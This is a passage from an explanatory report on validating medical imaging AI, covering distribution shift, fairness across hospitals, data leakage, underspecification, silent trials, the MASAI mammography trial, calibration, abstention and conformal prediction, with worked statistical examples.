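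Blum and colleagues consider the results on Philips machines poor even after this adjustment and suggest that some programmes may have to stop using the model on certain equipment. The case for this is somewhat weaker than the sensitivities alone suggest. The threshold selected with the Youden index for Philips machines happened to give high specificity, and the average of sensitivity and specificity there was 84.6%, not far below the 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE. A lower threshold would have found more cancers but raised more false alarms. The researchers also set and tested the thresholds on the same women, which makes all the adjusted figures look better than they should, and with 35 cancers the Philips sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The failure under the shared threshold is much clearer, and a programme that installed the model with one setting for all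 machines would have encountered it.

The likely cause is the training data. An executive at iCAD, the company that makes the model, said developers trained it on about six million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company hasn't published the details. Training on that many images, from more than 100 sites, evidently didn't make the model's scores comparable on a machine that was rare or absent in the data.

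The difference could also mislead a radiologist who sees the scores. A radiologist used to cancers scoring around 75 might dismiss a score of 28, even though 28 is typical for a cancer on a Philips machine. This is one way a model loses calibration when its setting changes.

### Fairness at a second hospital

A shift can harm some patients more than others. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and tested them on X-rays from five other sources. They measured fairness as the gap between two groups of patients in the rate of the most dangerous error. This rate was the share of ill patients the model missed or, for the label "no finding", the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model called healthy.

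In Boston, ordinary training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Methods that give more weight to the worst-served group, or that remove information about age, sex or race from the network's features, closed much of the gap with little loss of AUC. The models with the best AUCs in Boston also tended to have the best AUCs at the other hospitals. Fairness was far less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic that Yang and colleagues examined, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the link was positive but weak.

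Equal error rates at one hospital can become unequal at another because a shift need not affect both groups equally. If $G$ is the gap in error rates between women and men, and $\Delta$ is the change in each group's error rate after the move, then

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + (\Delta_{\text{women}} - \Delta_{\text{men}})$$

One model was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding. Its rate of wrongly calling patients healthy there was 0.1 percentage points lower for women than for men. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women (3.0 if calculated from the rounded figures). Making the model fairer at Stanford could not have prevented this, because the gap there was already close to zero.

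A method that equalises errors may do so by cancelling one bias with another. If a network tends to miss disease in women because of how their X-rays look at one hospital, training can offset this by raising women's scores. At a hospital where the original bias is smaller, the same offset makes the errors unequal in the other direction. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits one of their results. When they had only Boston data for choosing a model, picking the one with the smallest error gap worked less well at other hospitals than picking the one whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group. A network that can't easily tell men from women is less able to apply an offset only to women. Other networks have retained such information without relying on it much, so this measure can help in choosing among models but doesn't prove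 that any one of them is fair.

Yang and colleagues found that models whose error rates for "no finding" were more equal between groups had less equal calibration between those groups.

Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients, and to train their own if they have enough data. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes him as saying that developers' fairness guarantees "may not transfer to your population". Checking this requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. Of the six X-ray collections in the study, only those from Boston and Stanford record race, so the researchers could test whether models trained on the Boston data remained fair between racial groups only at Stanford.

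## Validation, from stress tests to randomised trials

Testing an outside model on local patients, as Zhang advises, gives a hospital only one kind of evidence. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, sorts the evidence into three levels. Technical validity is how well a model scores on existing scans, workflow validity is how well it fits into a department's work, and clinical validity is whether it changes treatment or improves patients' health. He thinks most studies stop at technical validity, though this is his judgement as a radiologist rather than a count. Many studies fall short even on technical validity.

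### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

Developers should at least test a model on people whose scans it was not trained on. This is easy to get wrong with MRI, because a brain scan is a stack of flat images called slices. Many developers train on single slices, which turns 200 people into thousands of images. If they shuffle all the slices together and hold some back for testing, nearly everyone will have slices in both the training and test sets. Slices of one brain look much alike, so the network can recognise the person and repeat the label it learned for them. This is a form of data leakage, in which information that would not be available for a new patient enters training.

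Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured the effect by training the same networks twice, once with each person's slices kept together and once with the slices shuffled. Half the people in each dataset had the disease, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the test accuracies for one of their three networks:

| Dataset | Split by patient | Split by slice |
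|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, 200 people | 66.1% | 97.0% |
| Alzheimer's disease, 34 people | 54.3% | 99.3% |
| Parkinson's disease, 200 people | 46.9% | 94.4% |
| Random labels, 200 people | 49.3% | 94.8% |

For the last row, the team gave each person a random label, unrelated to anything in their scans. The network still scored 94.8% with shuffled slices, purely by recognising people. The Parkinson's network did no better than guessing on new patients, even though its score with shuffled slices would have suggested a major advance.

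Yagis and colleagues list nine published studies of Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems with clear leakage of this kind, with accuracies from 90% to 99.9%. They admit that their networks fitted the training data too closely, so better training might have raised the patient-level scores and narrowed the gap. But the gap has persisted in newer work. In *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026), accuracy fell from 99.19% to 79.25% when the researchers split the data by person. The lower figure represents 42 of 53 people, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 88%.

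Public collections can make it hard to keep scans from the same patient out of both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a widely used set of 3,064 brain tumour slices that came from only 233 patients, about 13 each. If a developer puts a random 20% of the slices in the test set, almost every test slice will have another slice from the same patient in the training data, because the chance that the patient's other 12 slices are all in the test set is $0.2^{12}$, or about four in a billion. Other developers have copied these slices into larger collections without the patient IDs. In one such collection, the researchers could trace 201 test images to the original set, and 95.5% of those had another slice from the same patient in the training data. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports no exact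 duplicates in the original set, only very similar slices from the same patients, so deleting duplicate images would not solve the problem.

Leakage can also affect networks that take in the whole brain at once rather than slices. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) includes such networks among its cases of clear leakage, one with a reported accuracy of 99%. A team can also leak information by making altered copies of each scan before dividing the data, by choosing the most useful features with the test patients included, or by tuning the model on the test set. Readers often can't check whether leakage occurred. About 31% of the studies reviewed in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* used slices or smaller patches, and few of those that fed them to neural networks reported whether they had kept training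 and test patients separate.

Testing on a correct split between training and test data can show that something the model learned carries over to new patients from the same archive. As with CheXNet, though, the test can't reveal a shortcut present throughout that archive.

### How often developers test elsewhere

External validation can catch shortcuts that work at only one institution, but most studies omit it. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found it in 40 of 213 studies (18.8%). Another 166 tested only on data from the same source, and seven did not report how they tested. An older review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found external validation in 169 studies (31%), but 60 of those used public data for it.

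Even the 18.8% overstates how much independent testing was done, because most of the 40 studies trained on one public collection and tested on another, and very few used scans from independent hospitals. Public brain tumour collections contain scans copied from one another, so a supposedly external test may include patients from the model's training data. Brak and colleagues also compared scores for outlining tumours, which measure the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. The externally validated studies averaged 0.905 and the others 0.887, a difference that chance could explain. Much harder external tests would probably have produced lower scores, although the two groups of studies used different models and researchers may be more likely to publish an external test that went well.

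An external test can also become less reliable when developers reuse it. *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* notes that best practice limits the reuse of validation data. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a model on the same outside hospital's scans, and each AUC has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would score about 0.04 above its true AUC. If the team picks that version, it has used the scans for tuning and needs another hospital's scans for validation.

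Passing a test at one outside hospital is good evidence that a model works at that hospital at that time. The model may still be relying on shortcuts, since DeGrave and colleagues found with COVID-19 that some shortcuts also work at a new hospital. The drops in accuracy measured at other hospitals also vary too much to predict the result at the next one.

### Eighteen out of twenty

A model can score well overall and still fail for one group of patients, as happened with collapsed lungs and chest drains. Subgroup analysis calculates the score separately for each group, such as women, patients scanned on one make of machine, or those with a rare form of the disease. This is difficult for rare forms because there are few cases.

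Suppose a test includes 20 patients with a rare subtype of cancer and the model detects 18 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%. The simplest margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/20}$, about 13 points, which would put the upper end at 103%. Wilson's formula avoids such impossible values. With $\hat p$ for the measured share, $n$ for the number of cases and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

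$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a model detects 18 of 20 cases in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 70% to 97%, so it might miss anywhere from one case in 33 to almost one in three.

The team would need about 138 cases to reduce the margin to five points either way. If the subtype made up 2% of cancers and 0.7% of screened women had cancer, finding that many cases would take about a million mammograms.

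Checking many subgroups can make a model appear weak in one of them by chance. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% for each of 20 subtypes, and the test has 20 cases of each. Any given subtype has a 4.3% chance of scoring 75% or lower, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 59%. A team that finds one weak subgroup therefore needs new cases before concluding that the weakness is real. The team can analyse only the subgroups that someone has recorded, which is a serious limitation when nobody knows which biological differences matter.

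### Models that tie on the usual test

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score. This fails if versions with the same score behave differently in the clinic.

A small example shows how that can happen. Let $x_1$ measure a texture caused by the disease and $x_2$ a trace left by the scanner, and suppose that the two happen to be equal on every scan in the archive. A model computes the score

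$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same score on every archived scan. Model A, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, would therefore give identical scores on the training data and on any test set from the same archive. At a hospital whose scanner leaves no trace, $x_2$ is 0, so model A gives a diseased scan with $x_1 = 2$ a score of 1.8, while model B gives it 0.2.

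D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-back data. Which one it returns may depend on the random seed, a number that sets details such as the network's starting weights. In the two-hospital example, by contrast, the marker improved the score, so any well-trained model would have used it. With underspecification, a sound model exists that scores just as well, but nothing in the procedure favours it. Requiring the sound model therefore need not reduce accuracy.

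D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The copies had similar AUCs on the standard test of 3,712 images, but their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A statistical check suggested that the small size of the second test set did not fully explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly for the fifth.

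The same experiment with a model for skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy on some skin types varied between copies of the model, but only one type showed more variation than the sample size could easily explain (p = 0.03). The researchers call these results exploratory.

The clearest figures came from everyday photographs. Fifty copies of a standard network had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, 24 times as large. The copies' ranking on the ordinary test did not usefully predict their ranking on the pixelated one, so picking the top scorer would have been little better than choosing at random. A larger network, trained on far more photographs, was much more accurate, but its copies also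 varied more in stress tests than on the ordinary test.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two copies of the same network can differ by a statistically significant amount, a similar gap between two different networks may come from the random seed. This weakens many claims that one medical model beats another. The paper proposes adding seed variation to the statistical calculation.

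For a displaced fracture, engineers could tell models A and B apart because they know that a diagnosis should depend on the step in the bone and not on the trace left by the scanner. When the mechanism is unknown, they see $x_1$ and $x_2$ only as two textures and don't know which one should count. They can still distinguish the models by testing them on scans where the two textures do not occur together, but they have to guess what would separate the textures.

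### Designing a stress test

A stress test changes one chosen condition to see whether performance holds. Scanner settings are a sensible place to start, because they can alter measurements of a tumour when the tumour itself hasn't changed. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026) lists such settings, including the X-ray tube's voltage and current, slice thickness and image reconstruction method for CT, and magnet strength and the sequence of radio pulses for MRI. These settings affect measurements of brightness and texture more than measurements of shape. Models that rely on texture therefore need the most rigorous testing, and models often rely on texture when researchers can't name the sign of disease to look for.

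A team can apply the change to a whole test set, for example by adding the noise of a lower X-ray dose, and recalculate sensitivity and specificity. It should also compare the model's outputs for each patient before and after the change, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. Suppose the noise makes the model clear 15 diseased patients it had flagged and flag 15 other diseased patients it had missed. Sensitivity stays the same, but 30 patients receive a different answer. To test a suspected shortcut, the team can add it to or remove it from each scan, as DeGrave's group did with letter markers. The team should decide in advance how much change is acceptable and test several copies of the model trained with different random seeds, since one copy may pass by luck.

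Published research contains very little stress testing. Brak and colleagues looked for figures on how much performance fell with noise, lower resolution or a change of scanner or hospital, and found none in the 213 studies they reviewed. Their form may have missed some informal checks, but it is hard to explain the complete absence of figures that way. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends documenting tests with severe metal artefacts (streaks caused by implants) and unusual anatomy before doctors see any output.

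Stress tests are most useful for changes that don't affect the patient. A person's diagnosis should stay the same on a different scanner, and we can know this without understanding how the disease works. Even then, a failure can be ambiguous, because added noise may cause errors in a fragile model or hide a faint but real sign of disease from a good one. Testing a model's response to the disease itself is much harder. A team can alter a fracture on an X-ray and predict how the model's output should change, but it can't make a brain scan look "more depressed" when no one knows what that would look like. A model can therefore pass every test of scanner and image quality changes while still relying on patient characteristics that are irrelevant to the disease.

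### Silent trials

A stress test covers only the conditions its designers thought of. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on patients as they arrive but hides the output from the people treating them, so the trial can also reveal differences that nobody anticipated. Kelly and colleagues ran a silent trial at the London screening sites and found that a threshold was outdated.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto team's model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infnts' kidneys will need surgery for hydronephrosis, a swelling caused by poor drainage. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection, but 0.50 in a silent trial of 523 kidneys from August to December 2020. The model flagged every kidney in the trial, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

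The cause was the file type. The original images were JPEGs, a compressed format, and the new ones were PNGs, which store the picture differently. The team had also reasonably suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in, the AUC for the model using images alone rose to 0.84. After retraining on both sets of data, it reached 0.92 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys.

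No theory of kidney disease would have predicted this failure, and the change would not have troubled a radiologist. In the second trial, the team had set the threshold for 90% sensitivity, but the model detected 99% of the obstructed kidneys and cleared only 52% of the others, so the threshold had again failed to carry over. The safety check on subgroups was also weak. The paper reports a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with an interval from 100% to 100%, but the trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. By Wilson's formula, six out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 61%.

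Hospitals have no agreed way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found wide variation in methods and measures, and no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review and is also part of the Toronto team, wants silent trials to be mandatory. That seems sensible, since without one the file-format error would have reached infants' care.

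A silent trial can't measure the effect of acting on the AI's output, because nobody acts on it. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about microscope slides. A silent trial can check accuracy, speed and technical faults on incoming cases, but it can't directly establish that specialists would save time, and it can't show whether a doctor would follow a wrong answer. Selective verification also remains a problem.

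Some products reach the market with no published evidence stronger than a silent trial or a retrospective study. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* gives the highest level of published evidence it found for systems that read photographs of the eye. This was a randomised trial for LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic retinopathy. It was a silent trial for SELENA+ and Medios AI, and a retrospective study for OphtAI and MONA DR.

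### The MASAI trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' doctors use the model, so any other differences between the two groups should be due to luck. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86 such trials across medicine, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive result for their main measure. That share is probably too high, because most of the trials took place at a single centre and researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

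MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial, is far larger than most. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in the *Lancet*, reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. These radiologists also saw the system's output as an aid to detection.

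| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers. The ratio between the two groups' rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

#### What non-inferiority means here

MASAI was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to standard double reading, with a margin of 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval therefore had to be below 1.20, and it was only just below, at 1.18.

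Many news reports made more of the ratio. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) states that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction in the rate of interval cancers". The observed rate was indeed 12% lower, but the interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. With roughly 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, and most of the uncertainty comes from those small counts:

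$$\exp\left(\ln 0.88 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{82} + \tfrac{1}{93}}\right) = 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18$$

If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The trial would have needed about 570,000 women, 5.4 times as many as it had, for the confidence interval around a ratio of 0.88 to exclude 1.

The gain in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here counts interval cancers as missed. The published figures work out to about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group. That is about 76 more, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so probably had counterparts in the control group that were still undiagnosed at the end of follow-up. Some of those would have been found at the next screen, and others might never have caused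 harm.

If the control group's radiologists had found 76 more cancers of this slow-growing kind without preventing any interval cancers, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338/431), more than two-thirds of the observed gain. Part of the higher sensitivity could therefore be overdiagnosis. Some evidence counts against this. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 versus 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 versus 48). However, Gommers and colleagues report the interval cancer counts only descriptively, and later screening rounds would provide better evidence.

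The best-supported finding is that the AI system reduces radiologists' reading workload, by 44% according to Science Media Centre Spain. A screening programme short of radiologists could cut reading by that much without a large rise in missed cancers, which is a strong reason to adopt the system even if it prevents no interval cancers.

#### Reading every mammogram both ways

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, was prospective but not randomised. Two radiologists and an AI system read the same women's mammograms, and the researchers compared the cancers that different combinations of readers would have found. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* reports that AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists, and that AI with one radiologist did better than two radiologists. The review suggests that the AI system found more cancers and that the radiologists who discussed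 the flagged cases dismissed many of its false alarms.

Since each woman serves as her own comparison, this design needs far fewer women than MASAI to detect a difference in cancers found. But each woman had only one course of care, in which a flag from any reader could lead to further tests. The study therefore can't show how many interval cancers would have followed if the hospital had used only AI and one radiologist. MASAI could measure this because its two groups received different screening.

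Simulations on old scans are weaker evidence still. A Norwegian study of 30,724 archived examinations, discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), estimated that letting AI choose which scans go to a radiologist would cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. The estimate relies on the radiologists' past readings. Radiologists who knew that AI had already removed the easy cases might read the rest differently, and only a prospective study would show whether they do.

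### How far a trial can replace knowledge of mechanism

Apart from chance differences, randomisation balances the two groups on every characteristic, including those nobody has thought of. MASAI's result therefore doesn't depend on knowing which patterns the network responds to. Even if the network relied partly on something unrelated to cancer, the women in its group still had a similar rate of interval cancers, with much less reading by radiologists. London is right that a trial can do without an explanation when the question is whether this system worked in this programme.

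But MASAI depended on much existing knowledge about breast cancer. Its researchers could use interval cancers as their main measure, instead of waiting many years to count deaths, because decades of screening trials have linked early detection to fewer deaths. Radiologists could also check what the AI system flagged and reject it. Developers of a model that diagnosed depression from brain scans would have no early sign of success, so they would have to follow patients until differences in their health appeared, and no doctor could overrule the model by looking at the scan. Trials are harder to run and interpret when the disease mechanism is poorly understood, which is also when they are most needed.

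A trial's result also depends on the arrangement tested. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that MASAI covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The comparison was with double reading, but in the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a system that saves work by removing the second reading would save none there. The trial also provides little evidence about rare cancers. The two groups had about 775 cancers in total, so a subtype that made up 2% would have accounted for about 15, fewer than the 20 in the earlier example.

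AI software is updated faster than trials can test it. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, followed them for two years to count interval cancers, and published the result in January 2026. A version released in the meantime has not been tested in a trial, and nobody will enrol 100,000 women to test every update. A change to the mammography machine's software can matter as much as a change to the AI, as the Scottish recall rates showed.

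A screening programme could fill some of this gap with less work. It could run the old and new versions of the model on the same 100,000 archived mammograms, with their thresholds fixed, and pick out the women for whom the results differ. If there are 500, radiologists can review them all and in most cases judge which version is right, because they know what a breast cancer looks like. A stress test and a short silent trial would then check the new version on current machines. *AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials measure an outcome close to the one that matters to patients, which would make this check more convincing. But if the model uses a signal that no radiologist can see, the radiologists could not tell which version was right, and the programme would have to wait to see which women developed the disease.

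## Confidence, calibration and referral to a clinician

Even a successful trial gives average results for a group of patients, and some of the model's answers will still be wrong. Doctors could use such a model safely if it referred the cases it was unsure about to them. Researchers call this abstention. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans. If it refers 200 scans to a radiologist and 70 of its errors are among them, it makes only 30 errors on the 800 it answers, which lowers its error rate from 10% to 3.75%. If it picked the 200 at random, they would include about 20 of its errors, and the error rate on the rest would still be about 10%. Abstention therefore helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

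### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the scans with an output of 0.30, for example, 30% should show the disease. In general, for every output $r$:

$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{output} = r) = r$$

Few scans have exactly the same output, so researchers sort them into bins of similar outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the outputs and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of scans in each bin. With $n_b$ of $N$ scans in bin $b$, an average output of $\bar p_b$ and an observed frequency of $\bar y_b$:

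$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

In this example, every scan in a bin has the same output, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Output | Scans | With the disease | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 24 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.061. It is this low mainly because 600 of the 1,000 scans have low predicted probabilities that nearly match the actual rate of disease. For the 100 patients with the highest predicted probabilities, the gap between the prediction and the actual rate is 0.20.

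A low ECE doesn't make a model useful for finding doubtful cases. In the table, 179 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. A model that gave everyone an output of 0.179 would have an ECE of zero, but its AUC would be 0.5 and its confidence would be the same for every patient.

### Abstention below a confidence threshold

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model's confidence is the larger of its output $p$ and $1-p$, so outputs of 0.05 and 0.95 both mean a confidence of 0.95. Developers sort labelled scans that they did not use for training by confidence and look for the lowest threshold that leaves an acceptable error rate among the scans above it. In use, the model gives a diagnosis when its confidence reaches the threshold and refers the other patients to a clinician.

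The model in the table calls a scan diseased if the output is above 0.5. It misses 64 patients with the disease (24 + 40) and wrongly flags 85 without it (55 + 30), making 149 errors in 1,000 patients, or 14.9%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, it refers the 300 patients with outputs of 0.30 or 0.60 to a clinician. These patients account for 95 of the errors. The model makes the other 54 errors on the remaining 700 patients, an error rate of 7.7%. If its outputs had been calibrated, it would have made 40 errors on those 700.

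The model is wrong in 4% of the cases it confidently clears and 30% of those it confidently flags, a difference the average error rate hides. A hospital might therefore want separate confidence thresholds for clearing and flagging.

Shortcuts are a harder problem because they can make a model confident and wrong. A network that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs might give an untreated case an output of 0.03. Its confidence that the lung has not collapsed would be 0.97, too high for any practical threshold to trigger referral to a radiologist.

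Referral also works only if the clinician can settle the case. A radiologist can check a possible fracture by looking at the scan again, but a second look at an ultrasound won't show whether a thyroid tumour has a mutation, so a doubtful prediction needs a laboratory test. A patient with a doubtful diagnosis of depression from a brain scan would need the interview that the scan was supposed to supplement.

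### Detecting unfamiliar scans

A network produces an output for any image, including a scan of the wrong body part, and the output may be close to 0 or 1. Developers can add a separate check that measures how much a new scan differs from the archive. They run the archive's scans through the network and record the numbers in each one's representation, $h$. From these they calculate the average, $\mu$, and the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. A new scan's distance from the archive is then

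$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}$$

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, which vary independently in the archive. Both average 0, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. A scan with the values 2 and 0 has a distance of 2. A scan with the values 1 and 0.5 has a distance of $\sqrt{1 + 25}$, or 5.1, because the second number is almost never five standard deviations from its average.

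Developers set the cutoff so that, say, 99% of held-back archive scans fall below it, and the system refers any scan above it. The system will therefore also refer about 1% of ordinary scans. If 30 of 10,000 scans are unusual and the check catches 27 of them, clinicians will receive about 127 referrals, and only about one in five will be unusual.

The check works best for catching gross mistakes, such as the skull X-ray in PadChest. It is less useful when every scan changes at once. After the software upgrade in the Scottish screening programme, a check that responded to sharpness might have referred nearly every woman to a clinician. That would have usefully warned the engineers, but left the model with almost no scans to read.

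The check for unusual scans also can't detect when a familiar-looking scan has been misdiagnosed. The network may mistake an untreated collapsed lung for a healthy chest, and the check would not flag the scan because a healthy chest isn't unusual. And it can't distinguish an unfamiliar sign of disease from a harmless difference between scanners.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses and states how often such sets will contain the correct one, a share known as the coverage. A hospital that wants 90% coverage first collects some scans with known diagnoses, which the developers must not have used for training. For each scan, it calculates a score,

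$$s = 1 - p(\text{correct diagnosis})$$

which is high when the model gave the correct diagnosis a low probability. With $n$ scans and an allowed failure rate of $\alpha$, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the cutoff, $q$. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose own value of $1-p$ is no higher than $q$.

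With 99 scans and $\alpha = 0.10$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.22 for heart failure, 0.13 for a tumour and 0.05 for a normal scan. The set contains pneumonia and heart failure. A patient with a probability of 0.93 for a normal scan would get a set with one entry. The hospital could accept the answer in single-entry cases and refer everyone else.

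The guarantee is

$$P(\text{correct diagnosis is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Conformal prediction requires the new case to be exchangeable with the $n$ earlier ones, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely. This is true if they are all random draws from the same group of patients. With 99 earlier cases, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set of possible diagnoses includes the correct one.

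This argument does not depend on how the model works or on whether anyone understands the disease. A bad model has the same guarantee as a good one, though its sets will usually be larger and less useful.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all patients. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare cancer, the sets could omit the cancer in all 20 cases and still reach 90% coverage, as long as they included the correct diagnosis for at least 900 of the other 980. The hospital can calculate a separate cutoff for each diagnosis, but it needs at least nine cases of a disease for a usable cutoff at 90% coverage, and at least 99 cases at 99% coverage.

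Patients whose prediction set contains a single diagnosis may also face a higher error rate than the average suggests. A 90% guarantee allows 100 errors among 1,000 patients. Suppose 500 of them get a single diagnosis and the other 500 get long lists that always include the right one. All 100 errors could then be in the first group, and if the hospital accepted single diagnoses without review, 20% of them would be wrong. The guarantee also treats the diagnosis in the hospital record as correct, and those records contain errors.

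#### What distribution shift does to coverage

Patients at another hospital are not exchangeable with those used to set the cutoff. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of outpatients and 45% of patients in intensive care. If 90% of the cases used to set the cutoff were outpatients and the rest were in intensive care, coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. At a hospital where only 60% are outpatients, coverage falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%, but the software would still display 90%.

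If only the mix of patients has changed, the hospital can recalculate the cutoff with more weight on the kinds of case that have become more common, much as the prevalence correction reweights diseased and healthy cases. If a new scanner or treatment has changed how the disease looks, the hospital needs new labelled scans. Another 99 local cases would restore the guarantee until the next such change, but with so few cases the true coverage would often be about three percentage points above or below 90%.

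### Confidence at a second hospital

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how calibration changes between two real archives. They trained two common networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), using 191,027 X-rays from CheXpert, the Stanford collection. They tested both networks on 202 other CheXpert X-rays and about 1,800 from MIMIC-CXR in Boston.

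| | Stanford | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, DenseNet AUC | 0.935 | 0.810 |
| Collapsed lung, ResNet AUC | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| Fluid, DenseNet AUC | 0.926 | 0.853 |
| Fluid, ResNet AUC | 0.932 | 0.855 |
| Collapsed lung, ResNet ECE | 0.080 | 0.022 |
| Fluid, ResNet ECE | 0.100 | 0.181 |

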